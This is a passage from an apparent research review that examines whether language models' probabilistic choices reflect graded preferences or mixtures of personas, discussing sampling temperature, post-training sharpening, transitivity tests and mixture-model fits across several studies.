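They reply that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary. Training adjusts the weights to correct the probabilities at that setting, so those probabilities are the model's own estimates of what comes next. They make a similar case for top-p sampling with *p* = 1, which keeps every token and draws each with the probability the model gives it. A *p* close to 0 would make almost any model look consistent.

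Avoiding a distortion does not establish that the undistorted distribution measures credence, and Keeling and Street say that we lack a positive reason to think that it does.

As with belief, lowering the temperature does not strengthen any preferences a model has. But the case for 1 as the right temperature is weaker for preference than for belief. Claims held with 70% confidence should be true about 70% of the time, so rescaling 70% to 84% would make a well-calibrated model overconfident. There is no such standard for a preference between a kayak and a horse. Utilities have no natural unit, so a gap of 0.85 at temperature 1 and a gap of 1.69 at temperature 0.5 may describe the same preference on two scales.

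Buchanan and Foster's κ is the rate at which a model converts value into logits. It affects choices only through its ratio to the temperature, so running models with very different values of κ at temperature 1 does not put their preferences on a common scale. Temperature 1 is still a sensible convention, because it lets other researchers reproduce the splits and compare a model with itself.

Appealing to training to justify temperature 1 raises a further difficulty. A network trained to predict text learns how often text continues in a given way. If 70% of the relevant writers would take the kayak, a perfect predictor gives "kayak" a probability of 70%, however strongly each writer feels. Sun and Zhang similarly suggest that a model's probabilities for two brands may derive from market shares in its training data. Temperature 1 is special for a predictor because it leaves these learned frequencies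 unchanged, so the split it produces looks more like a survey of many people than the strength of one chooser's preference.

### Sharpening by post-training

Keeling and Street's case for temperature 1 relies on the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Chatbots then go through post-training, which includes instruction tuning and often reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards some replies over others. This later training can change the probabilities for reasons unrelated to prediction.

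A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting probabilities. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(reward/β) and renormalises. The log-odds between two replies therefore change by

(difference in reward) / β.

If the kayak reply earns 0.1 more reward than the horse reply and β is 0.1, the log-odds of kayak over horse rise by 1, and a 50–50 split becomes 73–27. With the same reward gap and a β of 0.02, they rise by 5, and the split becomes 99–1. Training rarely reaches the ideal solution, but the formula shows how a developer's choice of β can act like a temperature built into the weights.

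Buchanan and Foster's trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B are a practical example, because training could set κ without a matching change in the underlying values. Quadrupling κ has the same effect on a one-letter choice as cutting the temperature to a quarter, and turns a 70–30 split into 97–3. A sharp split can also come from habit, such as the fixed way the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B opens its answers to math problems.

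Post-training therefore weakens the argument for using temperature 1, at least as a guide to how strong a preference is. Sampling at temperature 1 still recovers the probabilities that the finished network computes, but it does not undo any sharpening the developer applied during post-training. Nobody can calculate the amount of that sharpening from the finished model's choices alone.

### What remains at temperature zero

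Temperature 0 should give the same reply to a prompt every time, but commercial systems do not guarantee this. Didenko and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation, which warns of this, and a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. When it used software that made each calculation independent of the other requests in the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical.

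At temperature 0, batching can flip an answer only where two tokens nearly tie, so a 70–30 split on a one-letter question should still become 100–0. Near-ties are more likely to occur somewhere in a long piece of reasoning, and one changed word can change the rest of the text. Trhlik and colleagues treated temperature 0 as deterministic and ran each comparison once, which is risky with up to 768 tokens of reasoning. Some of the larger drift at that setting may come from running each comparison only once.

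If a model still gives both answers at temperature 0 after reasoning, the immediate trigger is something unrelated to kayaks or horses, possibly the number of other requests on the server. But it can change the answer only if the model was already almost evenly split at some point in the text, perhaps between two synonyms or between two considerations.

Removing randomness by setting the temperature to 0 can make a study less precise. Didenko and colleagues cite a warning from Miller that this can move variation from repeated answers into differences between questions. Suppose a model's choice probabilities across many questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their variance is 1/12. At temperature 0 each becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. A researcher estimating the average then needs three times as many questions for the same precision as one who measures each probability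 accurately at temperature 1. The average can also shift. For example, if how common each probability is across questions is proportional to its size, the average rises from 2/3 at temperature 1 to 3/4 at temperature 0.

### Fixed and hidden settings

Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models in 2024, it fixed temperature and top-p at 1. This prevented temperature sweeps, but these are the values that Keeling and Street recommend.

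A hidden temperature is a bigger problem, and chat applications generally do not display the setting. An observed 70–30 split on a one-letter question could be a 60–40 split sharpened by a temperature of 0.5, or an 84–16 split flattened by a temperature of 2. If the application also truncates at a top-p of 0.9, a model that assigns the horse a probability of almost 10% could still choose the kayak in all of a hundred answers.

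## Tests for cycles in a model's choices

If a model picks a kayak over a horse, a horse over a bicycle, and a bicycle over a kayak, each 70% of the time, neither a single ranking nor a mixture of characters with consistent rankings fits its choices. Researchers have looked for such patterns in choices between gambles, in moral judgments, and in decisions about who should get housing first. One study found almost no violations, while another found them in most of its data. Much of the difference may come from how the studies pooled answers and how large a violation had to be to count.

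### Gambles

Song and colleagues used the kind of gambles that Tversky had used to try to get people to choose in cycles. In one set, the first gamble offers a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, the second an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will take the larger prize when comparing adjacent gambles. The same person may take the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last, which completes a cycle.

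Researchers gave five sets of five gambles to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used six formats, writing the chances as fractions or percentages and the prizes as bare numbers, with a dollar sign, or with the word "dollars". In each format, they asked about every pair ten times in each order, for 60,000 answers in all. Each model answered by completing the words "I choose Gamble" with a single token. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

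Song and colleagues computed two Bayes factors for each combination of language model, gamble set and format. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The first compared weak stochastic transitivity, where the majority choices follow a single ranking, with an unrestricted model that allows any choice rates. The second compared a mixture of rankings with the same unrestricted model. The researchers counted a value below 0.316 as a violation, a value above 3.16 as support, and anything in between as inconclusive.

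Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors indicated a violation, ten of the mixture and one of the single ranking. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt combined percentages with dollar signs, although the gambles were the same in every format.

The lack of violations is not strong evidence of ordered preferences. Song and colleagues pooled answers from the two presentation orders, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would have chosen each gamble in half of its 20 answers. The three rates around any cycle would add up to 1.5, well within the limit of 2. Mixtures cover only about 5% of all possible choice rates for five options, so if all rates are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor for a mixture can't exceed about 20. This model would have a Bayes factor of about 19 for a mixture and 1 for a single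 ranking, because 50–50 splits give no information about which gamble ranks higher.

Choices from the base versions, which had no chat or instruction training, consistently supported the mixture over the single ranking. That could mean the base versions had several rankings, but a model whose choices barely depended on the gambles would produce the same result.

Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the chat and instruct versions more variable. Post-training may instead have made their splits more lopsided, which would explain the violations at least as well. A model that stays close to 50–50 can't violate the triangle inequality, even if its preferences are inconsistent. More lopsided splits can make the same inconsistency large enough to detect.

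### Moral judgments

Wasson and colleagues asked five newer models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, which made 21 pairs. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care, and an American ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans, which violates loyalty. The researchers wrote all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probabilities from the first token at temperature 1, with reasoning turned off, and ran three tests on each set.

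| Test | What a set must do to pass | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak single ordering | Follow one ranking in at least half the choices on every pair | 36 |
| Decisive single ordering | Follow one ranking in at least nine-tenths of the choices on every pair | 8 |
| Mixture of orderings | Match some mixture of rankings on all 21 probabilities | 13 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the three tests on 10, 6 and 5 of its 12 sets. Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never passed the mixture test.

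Passing the weak test 36 times is far better than chance. Only 0.24% of the possible ways to choose a winner in all 21 pairs form a ranking, so a model that chose winners at random would probably have failed in all 60 sets.

But reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the triples that violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some changes were small, such as GPT-5.2 swapping two neighboring principles, but others nearly reversed the ranking. At the highest level of severity, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked the violation of liberty as the worst and the violation of loyalty as the least bad. Swapping the order within each pair reversed its ranking on 20 of the 21 pairs.

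A flip means that Grok favored the same number, "1" or "2", in both orders. A habit of answering with one number, the usual explanation for flips, fits poorly here. In the original order, Grok's ranking differed from GPT-5.2's on only one pair, and GPT-5.2's ranking barely changed when the order did. A habit could produce that result only if the act that GPT-5.2 judged worse happened to be in the favored position in nearly every pair.

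A mistake in matching the numbers back to the acts would produce the same pattern. Gemini's results are some evidence against this too. Its rankings also flipped, but its average over all its sets gives the same ranking as GPT-5.2's average. Wasson and colleagues have released the raw probabilities, so other researchers can check for such a mistake. Until someone does, the figure of 26 out of 30 may overstate how much presentation order matters.

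### What a failed mixture test rules out

Wasson and colleagues conclude that when a model's choices are transitive, a single ranking usually explains them. The 36 passes against 13 don't favor graded preference over persona mixture, because every random utility model is also a mixture of rankings. A Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian chooser would therefore pass the mixture test too, and the 47 sets that failed it count against one chooser with noisy values just as much as against several consistent characters.

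All 13 sets that passed the mixture test also passed the weak single-ordering test. In the other 23 sets that passed the weak test, the majority choices follow a ranking, but no random utility model can reproduce the sizes of the splits.

A failure rules out only the versions of the two readings in which an option's value doesn't depend on its position or on what it is compared with. Each of the 60 sets used a single presentation order, so any position bias was still in the data, and that alone can make a consistent chooser fail.

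For example, suppose a model values a bicycle above a horse by 2 in log-odds, and a horse above a kayak by 2, but adds 4 to whichever option comes first. The kayak comes first in both of its pairs, and the horse comes before the bicycle. The model then picks the kayak over the horse 88% of the time, the horse over the bicycle 88% of the time, and the bicycle over the kayak 50% of the time. These rates add up to 2.26, so the model fails the mixture test even though its values are consistent.

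### Small violations

The mixture test uses a program to search for weights on the 5,040 possible rankings that reproduce the 21 probabilities. A set fails if the best match is off by more than a small tolerance, but the manuscript has a placeholder instead of a value for that tolerance. The researchers read the probabilities directly, so they did not have to allow for sampling error. Sets can only pass or fail, so a violation just over the tolerance counts the same as a full cycle.

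The mixture test is so strict that a model can fail it even when its choices are very consistent for most purposes. In one set, Llama 4 followed a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair and still failed. GPT-5.2 did the same in two sets. Suppose a model picks A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 97% of the time. It then picks C over A 3% of the time, so the rates around the cycle are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.03. These add up to 2.01, which is over the limit of 2, so the model fails.

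Song and colleagues could not have detected a violation that small. With 20 answers per pair, the sum of three rates near 70% has a standard error of about 0.18. Their 11 violations in 600 tests and the other study's 47 failures in 60 sets could therefore come from models that are about equally consistent. The two studies would be easier to compare if both reported how far the rates exceeded the limit.

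### Cycles at other temperatures

Temperature also affects which models pass. Suppose a network averaged the three rankings of Jim's adviser within one computation and answered with a single letter. At temperature 1, each of the three rates around the cycle would be two-thirds, and their sum would be 2, the limit for a mixture. At temperature 0.5, the odds on each pair would rise from 2:1 to 4:1, so each rate would be 80% and the sum 2.4. At temperature 0, each rate would be 100%, and the model would cycle every time. A researcher who tested only at the lower temperatures would wrongly reject the mixture that produced the choices.

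A higher temperature can hide a violation in the same way. Three 70–30 splits around a cycle add up to 2.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 each becomes 60–40, and the sum falls to 1.8.

A single chooser with the same noise for every option passes the mixture test at every temperature, because its choice rates still depend only on the difference between the two options' values. So if a model that answers with one letter passes at temperature 1 but fails at 0.5, it is not a single chooser with the same noise for every option.

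The sets collected by Wasson and colleagues show how much difference temperature can make. Each answer was one token, so the results at the extremes of temperature follow from those at temperature 1, provided no pair was exactly tied.

| Temperature | Weak single ordering | Decisive single ordering | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 (as measured) | 36 | 8 | 13 |
| Very high | 36 | 0 | 60 |

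At temperature 0 every probability is 0 or 1, so the three tests are equivalent. At a very high temperature every split is close to 50–50, so some mixture of rankings can always match the splits. The number of sets that pass the mixture test therefore depends on how lopsided the splits are as well as on how consistent they are with each other. Only the weak test gives the same result at every temperature.

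### Improving one option

*Incoherent Values?* tests for cycles using two versions of the same option. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version, A+, to A, it should also prefer A+ to B. The researchers took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. For each pairing of an original outcome with a comparison outcome, a model passes if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

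GPT-5.4 Nano passed 25% of the time with reasoning off and 58% with reasoning on. The pass rate rose from 54% to 74% for the larger GPT-5.4 Mini and from 41% to 59% for the full GPT-5.4.

These failures can be evidence against a mixture of characters as well as against a single chooser. Suppose a model always picks A+ over A, picks A over B 90% of the time, and picks A+ over B only 80% of the time. The rates for picking A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+ are then 1, 0.9 and 0.2, which add up to 2.1. If every character prefers A+ to A, no mixture of them can produce the drop from 90% to 80%.

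However, the researchers used temperature 0, where a tiny change can look like a complete reversal, as in Sun and Zhang's example of the two diaper brands. A model can also easily pass the test by ignoring the options. If it always answers "A", its rate after pooling the two orders stays at 50% and so never falls.

### Counting cycles

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted cycles instead of measuring rates. They asked three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) which of two households should get housing help first, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. They report Kendall and Smith's (1940) coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when no three items form a cycle and 0 when there are as many cycles as possible. With many items, it is close to 1 − 4*r*, where *r* is the share of triples that form a cycle. Choices made by coin flip form a cycle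 in a quarter of triples on average, so they score about 0.

A Bradley–Terry chooser produces cycles mainly among nearly tied items, because upsets between distant items are very rare. Pokharel and colleagues prove that if the items are evenly spaced and the scale grows longer as items are added, the number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of items, *n*. The number of triples grows with the cube of *n*, so *r* falls roughly as 1/*n*². In their experiments, *r* stayed about the same as *n* increased. They conclude that the models' errors do not follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, in which close comparisons are hard and distant ones easy.

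Their design can't support that conclusion, because they varied the number of items by drawing random subsets from one fixed collection of comparisons. A random subset has, on average, the same share of cycles as the whole collection, whatever caused the cycles, so a Bradley–Terry chooser would also have shown a constant *r*. Extra items lengthen the scale in the proof, but in the experiment they only fill in a scale of fixed length.

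Near-ties could therefore still explain the cycles. Sampling noise probably contributed little, at least for one-letter answers, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.1, at which a model with a 70–30 split gives the favored answer more than 99.9% of the time. But they randomized which item came first, so a model that chose the first item whenever two were close would produce results that looked like coin flips for those pairs.

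Pokharel and colleagues also distinguish consistency within a run from stability between runs. A judge that drew a new ranking for each run would never produce a cycle, but its runs would disagree. In their tests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most stable final rankings on all four data sets but was the least consistent within a run on three of them.

Stable final rankings do not show that the same cycles appeared each time, because combining hundreds of comparisons averages out many errors. Repeating the comparisons within a particular cycle would be more useful. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A nearly every time, the rates of those three choices add up to almost 3, and no mixture of consistent characters can explain them. If the cycle appears only in some repeats, a mixture is still possible.

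### Averaging can hide cycles or create them

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets across all six levels of severity and both presentation orders. Four of the five models then passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Gemini had failed the mixture test on all 12 of its sets, but its average passed that test. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad.

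Averaging can turn a failure on the mixture test into a pass. If every individual set passes, the average must pass too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. Wasson and colleagues call the orderly averages an artifact and write that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets. Their own table contradicts this for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking also appears in both orders at the fourth level of severity.

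The word "artifact" fits the averaging across severity levels, because each level describes different acts, but averaging across presentation orders is a standard way to reduce position bias. For the example model that adds 4 to the first option, averaging the two orders lowers the sum from 2.26 to 1.63, so a consistent chooser correctly passes the test. The researchers averaged over severity and order together, so their result doesn't show which of the two made the models look consistent. Averaging the two orders within each level and testing the resulting 30 sets would separate the two effects.

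Averaging over orders can also hide a complete cycle. Suppose a model always names the first option, and the prompts put the kayak before the horse, the horse before the bicycle, and the bicycle before the kayak. The model's choices form a cycle every time, and reversing the orders reverses the cycle. Pooling the results from both sets of orders gives 50–50 on every pair.

Averaging can create a cycle too, as Wasson and colleagues show with an example.

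| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% |

The first set follows the ranking ABC and the second follows BCA. In the average, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A researcher who pooled choices from two wordings of a prompt could find this cycle even if the model's choices followed a ranking under each wording.

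Chawla and colleagues repeated their test of strong stochastic transitivity within a single prompt and a single presentation order to rule out cycles of this kind. They still found violations, so pooling can't explain all the inconsistency. But keeping the order fixed does not remove position bias. The model that adds 4 to the first option has consistent values, yet it violates the strong condition within one order. Averaging the log-odds from both orders before running the test would cancel this constant bias.

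## Fitting several hidden rankings to one model

Chawla and colleagues treat violations of strong stochastic transitivity as a sign that a model has several rankings, and they try to recover those rankings from its choices. They find that several rankings often predict a model's choices better than one. It is much less clear whether the rankings belong to characters, partly because similar rankings appear when the questions are about city sizes.

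The researchers tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks of 50 items each, which makes 1,225 pairs per task. Two tasks have right answers. In one, the models picked which of two US cities has more people, and in the other, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the third task, they picked the funnier of two jokes. The fourth came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, and the models chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each of the eight combinations repeatedly at the model's default temperature.

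### Testing for a single scale

The first test checks whether one scale with independent, identical noise could have produced the choices. Chawla and colleagues score each item by its average win rate against all others. They then fit a curve that predicts a pair's win rate from the gap between the two averages, allowing any shape that never falls as the gap widens. They simulate 1,000 data sets from this curve and check whether the real choices fall further short of the strong condition than the simulated ones.

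They usually did. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Within a single wording and order, this excess varied greatly between models and tasks. The median excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities. Both results are statistically significant, but the second is too small to be much evidence of how a model chooses.

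Even a large excess doesn't establish that a model has several rankings, because a Thurstonian chooser with unequal variances can fail the same test with only one ordering of its averages. Answer labels could also cause an excess. The published procedure draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them for all eight combinations of wording and order. If a model favors "D" over "Q", this biases its choices on pairs with those labels but not on other pairs, and holding the wording and order fixed doesn't remove the bias. Drawing new letters for every question would average it out.

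### The mixture model

Chawla and colleagues then fit up to five components, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores and its own rate of coin flips:

P(A,B) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) BTₖ(A,B) ].

Here πₖ is the share of choices that come from component *k*, αₖ is the share of that component's choices that are coin flips, and BTₖ(A,B) is the probability of choosing A over B based on its scores. The prior (the fit's starting assumptions) favors a small number of components.

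To summarise a fit, they compute an effective number of components,

exp( −Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ ),

which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 5 if five components share it equally. A 70–30 mixture scores 1.84. An asterisk in the table marks a fit that failed the researchers' own checks on whether the computation had settled.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
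| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

### The Moral Machine case

The researchers fitted the same model to human answers from the Moral Machine and found three components, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The effective number of components was 2.57. The largest component favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second roughly reverses this, favoring doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. The third is harder to describe.

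Gemma 4 31B has a single component, which resembles the largest human one (their rankings correlate at 0.68). On this account, Gemma 4 reflects the majority view and none of the minority views. Gemma 3 12B has two components, and neither matches either of the main human ones. Its overall ranking is almost unrelated to Gemma 4's (correlation 0.06).

The 59% is a share of comparisons, not of people. In the formula, each comparison has its own draw of a component, so the result is the same whether 59% of people always protect the vulnerable or everyone does so 59% of the time. A language model's choices are ambiguous in the same way.

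Gemma 4's single component also leaves much of its inconsistency unexplained. On the Moral Machine, its excess in the first test was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for GPT-OSS, which has an effective number of 3.86. OLMo also has only one component on half-lives, where its excess was 7.7 points. If hidden rankings were the main cause of the violations, the models with large violations should need more than one ranking.

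### Can choice rates identify the components?

Different mixtures can sometimes produce the same choice rates, and then no amount of data would show which one is right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that exact choice rates determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry components if there are at least five items. There are exceptions, but a randomly chosen mixture would almost never be one. Counting the rates and unknowns gives some idea of why five items are needed. Four items give six choice rates but seven unknowns (three score gaps per component and one weight), while five items give ten rates and nine unknowns.

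*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, lists many cases with more than two components as open. A model with five components and 50 items has about 250 unknowns and 1,225 pairwise choice rates to determine them. There are more rates than unknowns, but these theoretical results do not guarantee a unique answer.

The coin-flip term adds an ambiguity that no amount of data can remove. Suppose a model has one ranking and flips a coin in 30% of its choices. Every pair has exactly the same choice rate under a mixture that gives 70% weight to that ranking without coin flips and 30% to a second component that always flips coins. The effective number is 1 in the first description and 1.84 in the second, and only the prior favors one over the other. More generally, the choice rates depend on πₖ and αₖ only through πₖ(1 − αₖ), the share of all choices that follow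 component *k*'s scores. The effective number therefore depends partly on the prior whenever coin flips are common.

Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data from known mixtures. It worked well in most conditions but failed when coin flips dominated or when there were many components with similar scores. They report reliable recovery for up to four components and worse recovery for five, but their main tests used one, two, three and five components, not four. Four of the numbers in the table are above 4.

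All the artificial data also came from the model the researchers were fitting, so the tests show little about what happens when the model is slightly wrong. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved that for a broad class of mixtures, a small error in the assumed shape of the components makes the estimated number of components grow without limit as data accumulate. If the researcher sets a maximum, the estimate typically settles there. Their theorem doesn't directly cover this case, because a fixed set of pairs limits how many components the data could ever require, and the effective number discounts components with tiny weights. Still, estimates of 4.89 and 4.86 with a maximum of five closely resemble the pattern they describe.

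Position bias can make the assumed shape wrong. If a single chooser's options are spaced 2 apart in log-odds and whichever option comes first gains 5, then after pooling the two orders, neighboring options split about 52–48, while options four steps apart split 98–2. A Bradley–Terry scale that matches the 52% would predict only 59% for the distant pair. Two components can fit better if they agree on distant options and rank close ones in opposite orders. The fit could then produce two rankings for a chooser that has one ranking and a position bias.

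### Several prompts in one fit

Two of the four wordings assign the model a role, such as professional comedian in the jokes task, and the other two assign none. Chawla and colleagues reran their first test within each wording and order, but they fitted the mixture only to the pooled counts.

If the comedian prompt leads to one ranking and the plain prompt to another, the pooled data are a 50–50 mixture even if the model is perfectly consistent under each prompt. Two equal components give an effective number of 2, and GPT-OSS scores 2.00 on jokes and 1.99 on half-lives. Fitting the mixture separately to the prompts with and without a role would show whether this match is a coincidence, which it may be. If the second component disappeared in the separate fits, the two rankings would reflect the researchers' instructions rather than variation between samples from one prompt.

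The pooling matters a lot for the claim that a user who asks once may receive one of several hidden rankings, because most users don't have their prompt chosen at random from a set of four.

### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

The best evidence for the mixture is its performance on new pairs. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choice rates in each group with a model fitted to the other four. They compared the mixture with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and with a single Bradley–Terry ranking plus coin flips. The mixture matched or beat both in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

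This is good evidence that the extra components capture something real. A push from a randomly assigned letter, for example, would affect only its own pair and wouldn't help predict others. Greater flexibility alone can't explain the gains either, because a model that fits noise tends to predict new pairs worse.

But the gains don't track the number of components very well. The researchers write that the mixture had little advantage on cities and jokes because the fits there were nearly single-component, but their own estimates don't support this. Only three of the seven models have an effective number of components near 1 on cities, and only two do on jokes. The average for cities is 2.3, almost the same as the 2.4 for half-lives, where the gains were among the largest. Many of the extra components on cities therefore add little predictive power.

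The comparison also leaves out other models that could beat Bradley–Terry. Chawla and colleagues note that intransitive choices could also arise because a chooser compares options on several dimensions, or because its noise is correlated across comparisons, which they admit they haven't ruled out. A Thurstonian model with unequal variances is another obvious competitor. If it predicted the left-out pairs as well as the mixture did, the mixture's gains over Bradley–Terry would no longer favor several rankings.

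### From components to characters

The city task shows that a component may have little to do with a character. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's components, with weights of 29% and 12%, rank it third, nearly level with New York, while its largest component ranks it 41st. A persona explanation seems implausible here, because DeepSeek would have to enact one character who thinks Denver is enormous and another who thinks it is small.

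Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. They interpret the components on moral questions and jokes as coherent systems of value instead. The fitted model doesn't support that distinction, because its formula is the same in all four tasks. The researchers infer it from the subject of the questions. But a model can be confused about a moral question too. It might sometimes misread whether a pedestrian is crossing legally, or mix up whether it should name the person to save or the person to sacrifice. The second error would produce a component with exactly the reverse ranking.

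A persona in Beckmann and Butlin's sense should also be recognisable in more than one task. Chawla and colleagues fit each task separately, so nothing connects a component on jokes with a component on the Moral Machine. Gemma 4's 3.12 on jokes and 1.00 on the Moral Machine could mean that it has three characters who agree about ethics but find different jokes funny. They could equally mean that it has no lasting characters and is just inconsistent about jokes.

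The researchers say the components need independent validation and suggest looking for matching themes in the models' written reasoning. Suppose a model saves an executive over a child in some runs and the child in others. If its reasoning regularly appeals to the executive's social contribution in the first group and the child's vulnerability in the second, the components would at least correspond to different reasons, though one character might still hold both.

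Finding a single component doesn't show that there is a single character either. Suppose a network gives 70% weight to a character that picks the kayak over the horse 99% of the time, and 30% weight to one that picks the horse 99% of the time. The network picks the kayak about 70% of the time if it averages their probabilities, and 86% if it averages their log-odds. Averaging log-odds amounts to averaging the characters' scores, so the network's choices on every pair would follow an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the mixture model would then give one component, however much the two characters disagreed.

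### When a character's share depends on the question

The mixture model assumes that each component has the same share of the choices on every pair, as do tests based on the triangle inequality. This assumption would be natural if a persona were chosen at random before the question arrived, but a language model processes the question first, so the question could affect which persona answers.

Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, built a system without this restriction. It simulates a human population by prompting a language model with one of several written personas. A small trained network sets the chance of using each persona by comparing it with the question. In their example of film reviews, an art-house film may attract more critics and an action film more casual viewers. The system shows what a mixture with changing shares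 looks like, but it isn't evidence that ordinary models contain hidden personas, because its own personas are explicit.

If each character's share of the answers changes with the question, a model can produce cycles that a fixed mixture cannot. Suppose a holidaymaker ranks the kayak first, the horse second and the bicycle third, and a commuter has the reverse ranking. The holidaymaker answers 70% of the time when the choice is between the kayak and the horse, or between the horse and the bicycle. The choice between the bicycle and the kayak suggests transport, so the commuter answers it 70% of the time. The model then picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over the bicycle, and the bicycle over the kayak, each 70% of the time. These rates add up to 2.1, above the maximum of 2 for a fixed mixture, although each character's ranking is consistent.

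A violation of the triangle inequality therefore rules out consistent characters only if their shares are fixed. If the shares can change freely from pair to pair, two characters with opposite rankings can reproduce any choice rate on any pair. Choice rates then can't refute the persona account, and the account predicts nothing about a new pair. To be testable, it needs a rule for the shares, such as making them depend on the topic, and the rule has to predict choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it.

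Chawla and colleagues' results on held-out pairs are some evidence that fixed shares are a reasonable approximation for certain models and tasks. If the shares had varied greatly and unpredictably from pair to pair, a mixture with fixed shares would probably have predicted the held-out pairs poorly. The comparison with Bradley–Terry can't show how much better a model with varying shares would have done.

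### Why the other study rarely found a mixture

Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 sets of moral choices fit any mixture of rankings, which seems to contradict Chawla and colleagues. The test covers all the choice rates that a mixture of Bradley–Terry components can produce, including the effect of randomness within each component. So in the other 47 sets, no version of Chawla and colleagues' model could match the choice rates exactly.

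A model can fit better than its rival and still be wrong. Suppose three options form a cycle in which each beats the next 75% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model can do no better than 50% on each pair, an error of 25 points. The best mixture of rankings gives two-thirds on each pair, an error of about 8 points. The mixture fits much better, with a squared error nine times smaller, but it fails the exact test because the three rates add up to 2.25 and no mixture of rankings can exceed 2. Chawla and colleagues compared how well models fit, and Wasson and colleagues ran the exact kind of test.

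The studies also handled their data differently, which makes a mixture easier to find in one than in the other. Wasson and colleagues tested each presentation order separately, whereas Chawla and colleagues pooled two orders and four wordings before fitting any model. Pooling can turn a failure into a pass, as it did when Wasson and colleagues averaged Gemini's choices.

Wasson and colleagues' exact probabilities also reveal tiny violations that sampling error would hide in Chawla and colleagues' counts.

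No model appears in both studies. One study used large models, mostly commercial, with reasoning turned off. The other used smaller open-weight models, some of which reasoned before answering, at default temperatures that may have differed. Because temperature affects whether a mixture fits, even the same model could have given different results in each.

The existing data could resolve some of this. Fifty items have too many possible rankings to check them all, but Chawla and colleagues could test the triangle inequality on all 19,600 triples within each wording and order, and report how far the rates exceed the limit after allowing for sampling error. Large excesses would rule out every mixture with fixed shares for that prompt, however well the pooled fit predicts. If the excesses were small, most of the apparent conflict would come from the strictness of the exact test and from position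 bias.

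## Experiments that assign or vary the character

Researchers can tell a model which character to play and see how its answers change, rather than inferring the character from its choices. To test the 70–30 split, they would write several persona descriptions, put each one before the kayak question, and sample many answers under each. If the split comes from a persona mixture, some personas should nearly always choose the kayak and others should nearly always choose the horse. If every persona still splits 70–30, the randomness is within each persona and could be either a weak preference or noise.

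### Dividing up the variance

Count a kayak answer as 1 and a horse answer as 0. If the model picks the kayak with probability *p*, the variance of its answers is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for a 70–30 split. If persona *k* gives a share *w*ₖ of the answers and picks the kayak with probability *q*ₖ, then

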